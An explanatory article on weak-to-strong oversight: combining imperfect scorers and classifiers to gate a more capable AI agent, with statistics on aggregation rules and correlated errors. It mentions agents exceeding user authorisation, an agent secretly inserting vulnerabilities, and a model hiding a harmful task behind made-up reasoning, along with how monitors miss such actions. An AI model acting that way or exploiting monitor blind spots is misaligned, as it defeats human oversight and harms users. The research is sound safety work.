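# Weak-to-strong oversight: using several imperfect scorers to constrain a more capable AI agent

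## What weak-to-strong oversight is

Weak-to-strong oversight is the attempt to constrain a capable AI system using less capable supervisors. These may be small AI models, simple automatic checks, or people with too little time to review the work properly. The problem comes from AI safety research. It has become a practical one because AI systems now edit files, run commands and move money as well as answer questions, often over hundreds of steps that nobody checks individually.

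The *agent* is the more capable AI system, which proposes actions and carries them out. The *overseer* is the less capable party that supervises it. Overseers often have neither the skill to check the agent's work by redoing it nor the time to read all of it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The people who asked for the code cannot tell whether it does what they wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers their questions about it honestly.

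Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this volume could overwhelm human review long before AI produces anything beyond expert understanding. It quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Agents are also harder to follow than chatbots, because the overseer has to keep track of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). People who have to approve each step all day stop reading what they approve, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer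 chains of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. A careful engineer would probably do better than 13.6%, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating a product meant to replace manual approval. These caveats do not explain the decline over a session as easily.

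### The basic terms

An overseer acts through one or more *scorers*. A scorer is anything that gives a number to a proposed action, such as a small model, a rule that counts how many files a change touches, a person using a ten-point scale, or a reward model, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate an output. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the most fully developed method in this area, Calibrated Collective Oversight, which requires only that a scorer return a real number. The scorer doesn't need to understand the agent's goal or have a better action to suggest. The paper's definitions, with some of the names changed, are general enough for other methods too.

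At each step, the system faces a situation *s* and chooses from a finite set of *candidate actions*. The agent may generate these itself, or the environment may supply them, as with the legal moves in a game. The set always includes a *fallback action*, a cautious default such as deferring to a person or doing the minimum. Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback does no harm. This is a substantial assumption, since inaction can also do damage. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that suddenly stopping may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

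The *utility* of a candidate action *a*, written U(s, a), is the value that the agent's side gives to it. A high utility is not evidence that an action is safe, because if the agent has bad aims, harmful actions may have the highest utility.

Utilities and scores are available before anything happens. The *loss*, written ℓ, comes afterwards: it is a number from 0 to 1 that records how much harm the executed action did. In many applications it is simply 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The *violation rate* is the average loss over the actions taken so far:

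violation rate after n actions = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

The *target rate*, α, is the violation rate that the user is willing to accept. If 3 of an agent's first 40 actions had a loss of 1 and the rest had a loss of 0, the violation rate is 7.5%, which is too high for a user who set α at 5%. Users have a reason to accept some harm because the fallback is the only action that the method assumes to be harmless. Guaranteeing a rate of zero would require taking the fallback every time, which would leave little use for a capable agent.

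### Gate and training signal

Scores can be used as a *gate* or as a *training signal*. A gate uses them to decide which action the system carries out, without changing the agent. When scores are a training signal, developers use them to adjust the model's internal parameters so that it produces more of what scored well. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making chat assistants, people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behaviour they rated highly.

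Claude Code's auto mode is a gate in everyday use. It lets through routine actions, such as reading files, and sends potentially more damaging commands to a classifier, which allows or blocks each one before it runs. In the version described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's mid-range models. It saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. On 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The second sample is small, but the classifier is plainly imperfect. It can still be worth having, since auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in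 the later experiment with paid testers. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The two uses differ most when the scorer is wrong. A gate's mistake lets one bad action through or blocks one good one, but it doesn't change the agent. If the scorer is used for training, the agent may learn to produce whatever the scorer wrongly rates highly. However, Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weak model's labels consistently did better than the weak model. A gate can't provide this advantage because it can only select from what the agent proposes.

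Developers typically use the outputs of models they trust to fine-tune a more capable model that they trust less, according to the lay summary of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Overman and Bayati instead use the trusted models to block the more capable model's actions.

### Where the idea came from

Amodei and colleagues introduced the problem of "scalable oversight" in 2016 with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its designers would judge the robot by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that check may learn to push the mess under the rug. The paper suggested combining a few slow, careful judgements with many quick, imperfect ones. It also proposed combining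 several reward functions, for example by taking their average or minimum, because a combination might be harder to game than a single function. It warned, however, that some bad behaviour might fool all of the functions together, a risk that underlies most of the later difficulties with panels of scorers.

By 2022 the worry had shifted from overseers' lack of time, the concern in 2016, to their lack of ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, people without specialist knowledge answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They did up to 36 percentage points better than they had alone, and about 10 points better than the assistant. The result was encouraging,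 but the experiment was small, with 100 questions and four participants' results for each of two tasks, and every question had a single correct answer that the experimenters could look up.

The term "weak-to-strong" comes from Burns and colleagues (2023). They reasoned that superhuman models do not yet exist, but researchers can study how people might supervise them by having a small model stand in for the human. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. They distinguished this work from scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervision, because they were studying how much a strong model can learn from supervision that stays poor. Usage has since loosened, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight simply as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

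Overman and Bayati say that most of these methods came without a formal guarantee and that most dealt with single answers. They are recommending a rival method, but their description is largely fair. Debate, for example, is a prominent 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. The evidence for it is still mainly theoretical, according to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Another approach is to score each intermediate step of a model's reasoning. Its best evidence is in mathematics and programming, and the same review notes that open-ended agent work often lacks the step-by-step labels this approach needs.

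*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved for several settings that the judge of a debate can check the solution to a computational problem with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. For a legal contract, that would mean showing a human rater only a handful of sentences, even if the contract is long. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends this kind of result to protocols with one AI system in place of two debaters. These theorems guarantee that an answer is correct, but they do not limit how often an agent does something harmful over a month of work.

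Mistakes are more serious when an agent takes a sequence of actions than when it gives a single answer, because errors build up and an early action can rule out later options. But a sequence also gives the overseer a record of outcomes, from which the system can learn whether it has been too lax.

Little of this research is used in practice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The gates already in production are simpler. One example is auto mode, for which Anthropic has published measured error rates but no bound on future harm.

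### An example with three patches

Suppose a software agent has to fix a bug and offers three patches. This example is based on a test that Overman and Bayati ran on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. Their agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and each patch's utility was the number of working turns allotted to it, divided by twelve. The numbers below are invented.

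| Candidate action | Utility | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough patch | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Medium patch | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimal patch (fallback) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The scorers mark each patch from 0 to 1, and a higher mark means the scorer finds less to object to. Without oversight, the system would submit the thorough patch, which has the highest utility. Scorers 1 and 2 mark that patch well below the minimal one, while scorer 3 gives the two the same mark. The table doesn't show whether the thorough patch hides a security hole that scorer 3 missed because it looked at the wrong files, or whether the patch is fine and scorers 1 and 2 simply mark down long changes. If there is a hole and the system submits the patch, the loss is 1, though it may be weeks before anyone finds out.

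The medium patch raises a different problem. Scorer 1 rates it slightly below the fallback, and scorer 3 rates it slightly above. It is not obvious whether a score above the fallback should count in a patch's favour, count against it as another departure from the safe default, or make no difference.

### The path of a proposal

In a full system of this kind, a proposal meets the parts in the following order:

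1. The agent puts forward its candidate actions, each with a utility. The fallback is among them.
2. Every scorer marks every candidate.
3. A rule combines the marks into one judgement on each candidate. In Calibrated Collective Oversight this judgement is a *penalty* (Δ), the total amount by which the scorers' marks for an action differ from their marks for the fallback.
4. The gate weighs the penalty against the utility and picks an action. The weight on the penalty is the *strictness* (λ). At zero the scorers have no influence, and as it rises the choice moves towards the fallback.
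5. The system carries out the chosen action.
6. A person, a test or another model determines the loss, at once or after a delay.
7. The system raises the strictness if the loss was above the target rate and lowers it if the loss was below, and the agent makes its next proposal.

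## Combining several scores into one judgement

The three patches in the example have nine marks between them, but a gate needs one judgement on each patch. Depending on which common rule is used to combine the marks, the system submits the thorough patch, the medium one or the minimal one.

To compare the rules, suppose the system submits the patch with the highest utility among those whose combined judgement is at least 0.75. This is simpler than Calibrated Collective Oversight, which trades the penalty off against the utility. In the formulas below, k is the number of scorers and q₁ to qₖ are their marks for one patch.

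### Rules that treat all scorers alike

The simplest rule is the mean:

mean = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / k

Averaging works well against random noise. If the scorers' errors are independent and about equally large, averaging k scores divides the typical error by √k, so a panel of nine has a third of the error of a single scorer. In the example, the thorough patch averages 0.57 and the other two each average 0.80. The system submits the medium patch because it has a higher utility than the minimal one.

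One scorer with a very large error can distort the mean. A scale from 0 to 1 limits the distortion, but some reward models have no upper limit on their scores. If scorer 3 were one of these, a mark of 1.35 would raise the thorough patch's mean to the 0.75 bar despite the other two marks. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a model trained on the mean can still exploit a single scorer that overrates its outputs. The median, or a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest marks, is less sensitive to one extreme mark.

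A majority vote turns each mark into a yes or a no:

vote of scorer i = 1 if qᵢ ≥ threshold, otherwise 0; the patch passes if more than half of the votes are 1

Even a very inflated mark now counts as only one vote. Majority voting gives the right result when only a minority of the panel is wrong, but it makes errors more likely when most scorers are usually wrong. With three independent scorers, the majority is right 89.6% of the time if each scorer is right 80% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the medium patch passes by two votes to one and the thorough patch fails. At 0.5, the thorough patch passes because scorer 2 gave it exactly 0.5.

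Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, show how giving each scorer an equal vote can go wrong. For each of 26 design tasks, they had GPT-5.4 write 50 small programs to check whether a room layout or poster matched a description. Majority voting worked well when the programs were about equally good. But on some tasks, most of the programs rejected acceptable designs and outvoted the better programs. The widest gap was on a poster task, where the majority vote had an F1 score of 0.06 and the single program that had done best on about ten labelled examples scored 0.95. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.)

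The threshold can also be adjusted after each outcome. Overman and Bayati tested a majority vote that did this, and in steady conditions it did about as well as their own method. They then started with a 20% chance that the agent had secret instructions to insert a vulnerability and raised it to 80% partway through. The vote's violation rate rose well above the target, while their method's rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of it.

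The minimum is much stricter:

minimum = the lowest of q₁, …, qₖ

If the panel uses the minimum score, a bad action can pass only if every scorer overrates it. In the example, only the minimal patch passes, because scorer 1 gave the medium patch 0.7. The drawback is false alarms, which become more common as the panel grows. If ten independent scorers each wrongly mark down 5% of harmless actions, the minimum blocks about 40% of them. A single scorer that marks everything down would stop the agent.

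Coste and colleagues also tested a compromise, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

judgement = mean − c × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the marks from their mean, and c is a weight the user chooses. If one scorer overrates an action and the others do not, the variance rises and the judgement falls. The right value of c depends on the scale of the marks. Coste and colleagues got good results with 0.5, but marks between 0 and 1 never have a variance above 0.25, so this weight changes little in the example. The medium patch drops from 0.80 to 0.797 and still passes. It fails only when c exceeds 7.5.

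With weights this large, raising a scorer's mark can lower the judgement. When c is 10, raising scorer 3's mark for the medium patch from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the judgement from 0.744 to 0.733, because the extra disagreement adds more to the penalty than the higher mark adds to the mean. A more serious weakness is that the penalty disappears when all the scorers make the same mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes the same problem with a related measure, the entropy of a panel's votes, which is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if it is wrong.

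### Weighting scorers by accuracy

If the designers know how accurate each scorer is, they can give the better ones more influence. Suppose scorer i votes correctly with probability pᵢ, on good and bad patches alike, and the scorers err independently. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patch is acceptable are then the odds before any vote, multiplied by pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) for each scorer i that votes yes and divided by the same ratio for each that votes no.

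A scorer that is right 90% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 9, and one that is right 60% of the time changes them by a factor of 1.5. A scorer that guesses at random has no effect. One 90% scorer therefore outweighs five 60% scorers that vote the other way.

The example gives opposite results depending on which scorer is most accurate. Here the votes use a threshold of 0.75 and the odds start even. If scorer 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the odds for the medium patch are 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25, a probability of 20%, and only the minimal patch passes. If scorer 3 is instead the one that is right 90% of the time, the odds for the thorough patch are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, a probability of 80%, and the system submits it.

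| Rule | Thorough | Medium | Minimal | Patch submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Medium |
| Majority vote, threshold 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Medium |
| Majority vote, threshold 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Thorough |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Minimal |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Medium |
| Mean − 10 × variance | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.80 | Minimal |
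| Weighted, scorer 1 at 90% | 10% | 20% | 95% | Minimal |
| Weighted, scorer 3 at 90% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Thorough |

Weighting the scorers can produce a sound judgement even when most of them are poor, which a majority vote cannot do. But the weights have to be right, and the nine marks don't show which scorer should get the most weight.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

With plenty of labelled cases, the overseer could count how often each scorer was right, but labels are usually scarce because they require careful checking that the overseer has no time for. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each scorer's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between scorers.

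A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose that three scorers vote on thousands of patches and nobody knows which patches are good. Scorers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of them, scorers 1 and 3 on 66%, and scorers 2 and 3 on 62%. Two scorers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

agreement of scorers 1 and 2 = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let e = 2p − 1, which measures how much better than guessing a scorer is. The equation then becomes 2 × agreement − 1 = e₁e₂. The three agreement rates give e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32 and e₂e₃ = 0.24. So e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This makes e₁ 0.8, which means scorer 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for scorer 2 and 70% for scorer 3.

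Scorers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as scorers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. A method that estimates accuracy from agreement therefore has to assume that most scorers do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full procedure allows more than two possible answers, and different error rates for each. It starts by guessing the correct answer to every item, for example by taking the majority's answer. From these guesses it calculates how often each scorer gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. It then uses those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each possible answer to an item is correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

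The procedure needs a lot of data because it has to estimate 20 probabilities for each scorer on a five-point scale and 90 on a ten-point scale. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared this procedure with simpler rules and with a new method that uses the order of the points on the scale and needs only five numbers per scorer on a five-point scale. The test used 100 random panels of five language models, which rated news summaries, dialogue replies and translations. The figures are correlations with human ratings, first for samples of 50 items and then for the whole dataset.

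| Rule | Summaries (50 / 1,600) | Dialogue (50 / 360) | Translations (50 / 19,725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Median | 0.524 / 0.548 | 0.683 / 0.669 | 0.430 / 0.427 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Ahn's method | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

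Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain mean on all three datasets with 50 items, but slightly better with all the items. Even the best method gained less than 0.03 over the mean, and the trimmed mean, which has no parameters to estimate, often did almost as well. Ahn's theoretical result helps explain these small gains: when scorers differ only slightly in reliability, the gain from weighting grows with the square of the spread in their reliability, so weighting similar scorers gains almost nothing.

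Ahn also warns that weights learned from the scorers alone carry over any bias that all the scorers share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) argues that the assumption of independent errors fits language models badly because the models share training data, designs and prompts.

### Weaver

Weaver, a method first released in June 2025, applies the same idea to much more varied scorers. It comes from weak supervision, a family of techniques for labelling data cheaply by combining many unreliable signals. In the main experiment in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver then had to pick a correct answer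 using 33 scorers, some of them reward models and the others language models prompted to act as judges.

The method first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into yes-or-no votes, using a few labelled questions to help set the threshold. It then drops scorers that give nearly the same vote to everything. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it drops any scorer whose share of yes votes falls outside that range. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops scorers that approve more than 80% of answers, and if more than 80% are correct, it drops those that approve fewer than 20%. In one comparison, dropping the extreme scorers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

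Weaver then estimates the accuracy of the remaining scorers from their agreement in pairs. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, tᵢ the probability that scorer i approves a correct answer, and fᵢ the probability that it approves an incorrect one. If the errors are independent, then for every pair of scorers i and j:

P(both vote yes) = π tᵢ tⱼ + (1 − π) fᵢ fⱼ

Weaver calculates the left-hand side from the votes and estimates π from the labelled questions. It then searches numerically for the values of t and f that best fit all the pairs and each scorer's overall share of yes votes. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

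Running dozens of large models on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities directly. On a benchmark of hard science questions, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of question.

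On average, Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time. Plain averaging of ten leading reward models reached 69.1%, majority voting reached 72.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. Weaver's leads over averaging and voting overstate the value of weighting, because majority voting takes the most common of the 100 answers without using any scorers, and the plain average used ten scorers while Weaver used up to 33. When both methods used the same scorers, Weaver still beat plain averaging by between 2.4 and 10.1 percentage points.

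Weaver needs few labels. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its average accuracy was 79.0%. Labelling 1% of the questions, about five to ten per benchmark, raised it to 84.5%, though another table in the paper gives 87.5% for the same share. Labelling 5% raised it to 87.5%, and more labels made no further difference. Methods that learn their weights directly from labels need more of them, and lost 20.1% in accuracy on average when they had 1% of the labels instead of all of them. *FUSE* (2026) presents a later method that uses no labels.

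There is some disagreement about whether to drop poor scorers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited supply of labels is usually better spent on calibrating the whole panel than on keeping only the most accurate members. This is consistent with the Weaver result, because Weaver drops scorers that give almost every answer the same vote, not those that rank low in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested Weaver separately. With about ten labelled designs per task, it had the best F1 score on 18 of their 26 tasks. It averaged 0.84 on room layouts and 0.79 on posters, while majority voting averaged 0.79 and 0.62. But Weaver's usual filter failed on these tasks, and they had to build a stricter one from the labelled examples. When they used four language models as judges instead of the programs, Weaver scored 0.25 on room layouts described in text, and majority voting scored 0.49.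 Part of the reason may be that four judges give only six pairs to compare.

Overseeing an agent with Weaver would be harder than these tests. The scorers in the main experiment were "weak" because they were inaccurate, and some were as large as the model that wrote the answers. That model also had no incentive to deceive them. An agent's harmful actions may also be rare. If 1% of its actions are harmful, a random sample of ten labelled actions will contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time, so it would help little in setting a threshold or estimating π.

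### Letting the scorers talk first

All of these rules take the marks as they are. If scorer 3 missed a security hole because it looked at the wrong files, a formula can at best give its mark less weight, while a discussion might correct the mark.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested this with three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged chat messages, typically about seven words long, for up to ten rounds. They were told to try to reach a consensus, and almost always did. The paper mainly compared each group's consensus with the mean of its members' original answers.

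The consensus was more accurate in all four studies:

- In the first, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, from 14 photographs. Discussion reduced the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.195 to 0.164. Letting the models see each other's numbers without talking helped less.
- In the second, they rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had accepted for oral presentation and half of which it had rejected.
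- In the third, they looked for hidden harmful behaviour in transcripts of an AI agent's work.
- In the fourth, they forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Pooled consensus forecasts beat pooled independent ones on 31 of the 44, and were about as accurate as prices on the betting market Polymarket.

The third study is the closest to weak-to-strong oversight. Its 50 transcripts came from an existing dataset in which Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, carried out office tasks. In 25 transcripts, the agent also had a hidden harmful task, which it planned in a private scratchpad while showing made-up innocent reasoning. In the other 25, it had only the office task. The small models read the agent's commands and visible reasoning, then rated how suspicious its behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 10. Each transcript received 18 independent ratings and 6 group ratings.

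Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues analysed only the 25 harmful transcripts, because ratings of the harmless ones had almost no room to improve. No harmless transcript had an average rating above 2.7 before discussion or 2.8 after it. On 19 of the harmful transcripts, the groups' ratings were closer to the truth than the independent ratings. Each model then rated the transcripts again in private, and these ratings were more accurate than its original ones, mostly because it repeated the consensus.

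This is encouraging but limited evidence. The 149 group discussions in the analysis are repeated runs of the same three models on the same 25 transcripts, all from one agent. On harmful transcripts, any general rise in suspicion counts as an improvement. The low ratings on the harmless half make it unlikely that the models became more suspicious of everything, but harmless work that looks odd would be a better test. The result also covers only how high the ratings were, so it does not show how many more harmful transcripts a gate would have stopped.

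Discussion seems to help only when the models are different. The first two studies also tried groups of three copies of one model, and discussion did not improve on the average of the copies' separate answers for any of the three models. This fits the idea that copies tend to make the same mistakes and have little to correct in each other.

Mixed groups also did not always beat their best member. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the papers. On the agent transcripts, Anthropic's model was slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Google's was the least accurate of the three. An overseer who knew which model was best for a task could often skip the discussion, but the models' ranking changed from task to task.

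Accuracy weighting is one way to look for the best model, but it conflicts with discussion if the system applies it afterwards. On the harmful transcripts, 417 of the 447 private ratings that followed a consensus repeated it exactly. Such ratings are almost no help in identifying which scorer is accurate, so a system that uses both techniques should estimate accuracy from the models' ratings from before the discussion.

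## Why a panel is worth fewer votes than it has members

Most of the rules above work best when scorers err independently, and several assume that they do. Language models tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, so a panel of them provides less information than the same number of independent scorers would. The loss depends mainly on how strongly their errors are correlated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

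The classic argument for large panels is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%.

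For example, if each scorer is right 70% of the time, a panel is right 78.4% of the time with three members, 90.1% with nine and 97.4% with 21.

Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they see the same evidence, use the same concepts or face the same distractions.

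Suppose that 80% of an agent's patches are ordinary, and each scorer judges these correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the harmful part looks like routine maintenance, and each scorer is right about only 30% of them. Each scorer is still right 70% of the time overall. But a panel of nine is now right 80.4% of the time instead of 90.1%, and no panel of any size gets above 81%. A very large panel would be right about almost all the ordinary patches and wrong about almost all the misleading ones.

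### The effective number of scorers

The effective number of scorers is the number of independent scorers that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of scorers on the panel and φ is the average correlation between two scorers' errors. φ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the scorers always make the same errors.

The formula comes from survey statistics, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive it for panels of AI models. Suppose each scorer's error has variance σ². The variance of the sum of k errors includes k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances, which average φσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's mean error:

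variance of the mean error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For m independent scorers, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting this equal to the panel's variance and solving for m gives the panel's effective number of scorers, which approaches a ceiling of 1/φ as k grows.

| Average correlation φ | 3 scorers | 10 scorers | 100 scorers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
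| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

In the example with misleading patches, φ is 0.19, so nine scorers are worth about 3.6 independent ones. This fits the panel's accuracy of 80.4%, since a panel of three independent scorers would reach 78.4% and a panel of five would reach 83.7%. The formula is exact for the variance of a mean when the scorers' errors are equally large, but it is only a guide to the accuracy of a majority vote.

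### Nine models worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct.

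On the first dataset, MNLI, φ was 0.391 and the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli then simulated a panel with the same individual error patterns, allowing for the difficulty of each item, but drew every vote independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. (Condorcet's theorem would give about 87% for nine voters of this average accuracy, but it assumes two options. With three labels, wrong votes can split between two of them.)

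Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where the models choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Dataset | φ | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Independent panel (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

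The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member, although finding the best member requires labelled cases. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict was also weaker evidence than it looks.

Most of the information came from the first few models. Panels of five were worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding the last four models contributed only 0.22 more. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Rewording the prompt barely changed φ, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

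Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, and 36 of the 51 items that every model got wrong came from that third. But ambiguity does not explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ambiguity is also less likely to explain shared errors on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

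Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three main datasets. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the same pool of human labels also determined which answers were correct.

### Copies of one model

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found a similar effective number with 21 scorers, made by giving each of seven models three prompts. The scorers checked whether product descriptions supported a stated detail, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The average correlation between scorers was 0.36, so the 21 scorers were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation averaged 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models.

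At a correlation of 0.53, ten copies of one model with different prompts would be worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.53) = 1.7 votes, and no number of copies would be worth more than 1.9. The 0.53 comes from a task about product descriptions, so it is at best a rough guide to scorers that judge an agent's actions, such as the ten in one of Overman and Bayati's experiments.

Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat its best member, 95.2% to 92.1%. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with them, which biases the comparison in the panel's favor. An expert who checked 400 of these labels would have overturned 3%, so most were probably right. A panel worth 2.6 votes can still be useful, but most of its benefit comes from using different models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, and one model with three prompts averaged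 89.9%.

### Why better weights gained so little

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy with better weights. The Dawid and Skene procedure did worse than a majority vote on MNLI, scoring 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it gained 0.8 points and closed 10.5% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which used the correlations themselves, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI, and Kohli considers it unstable.

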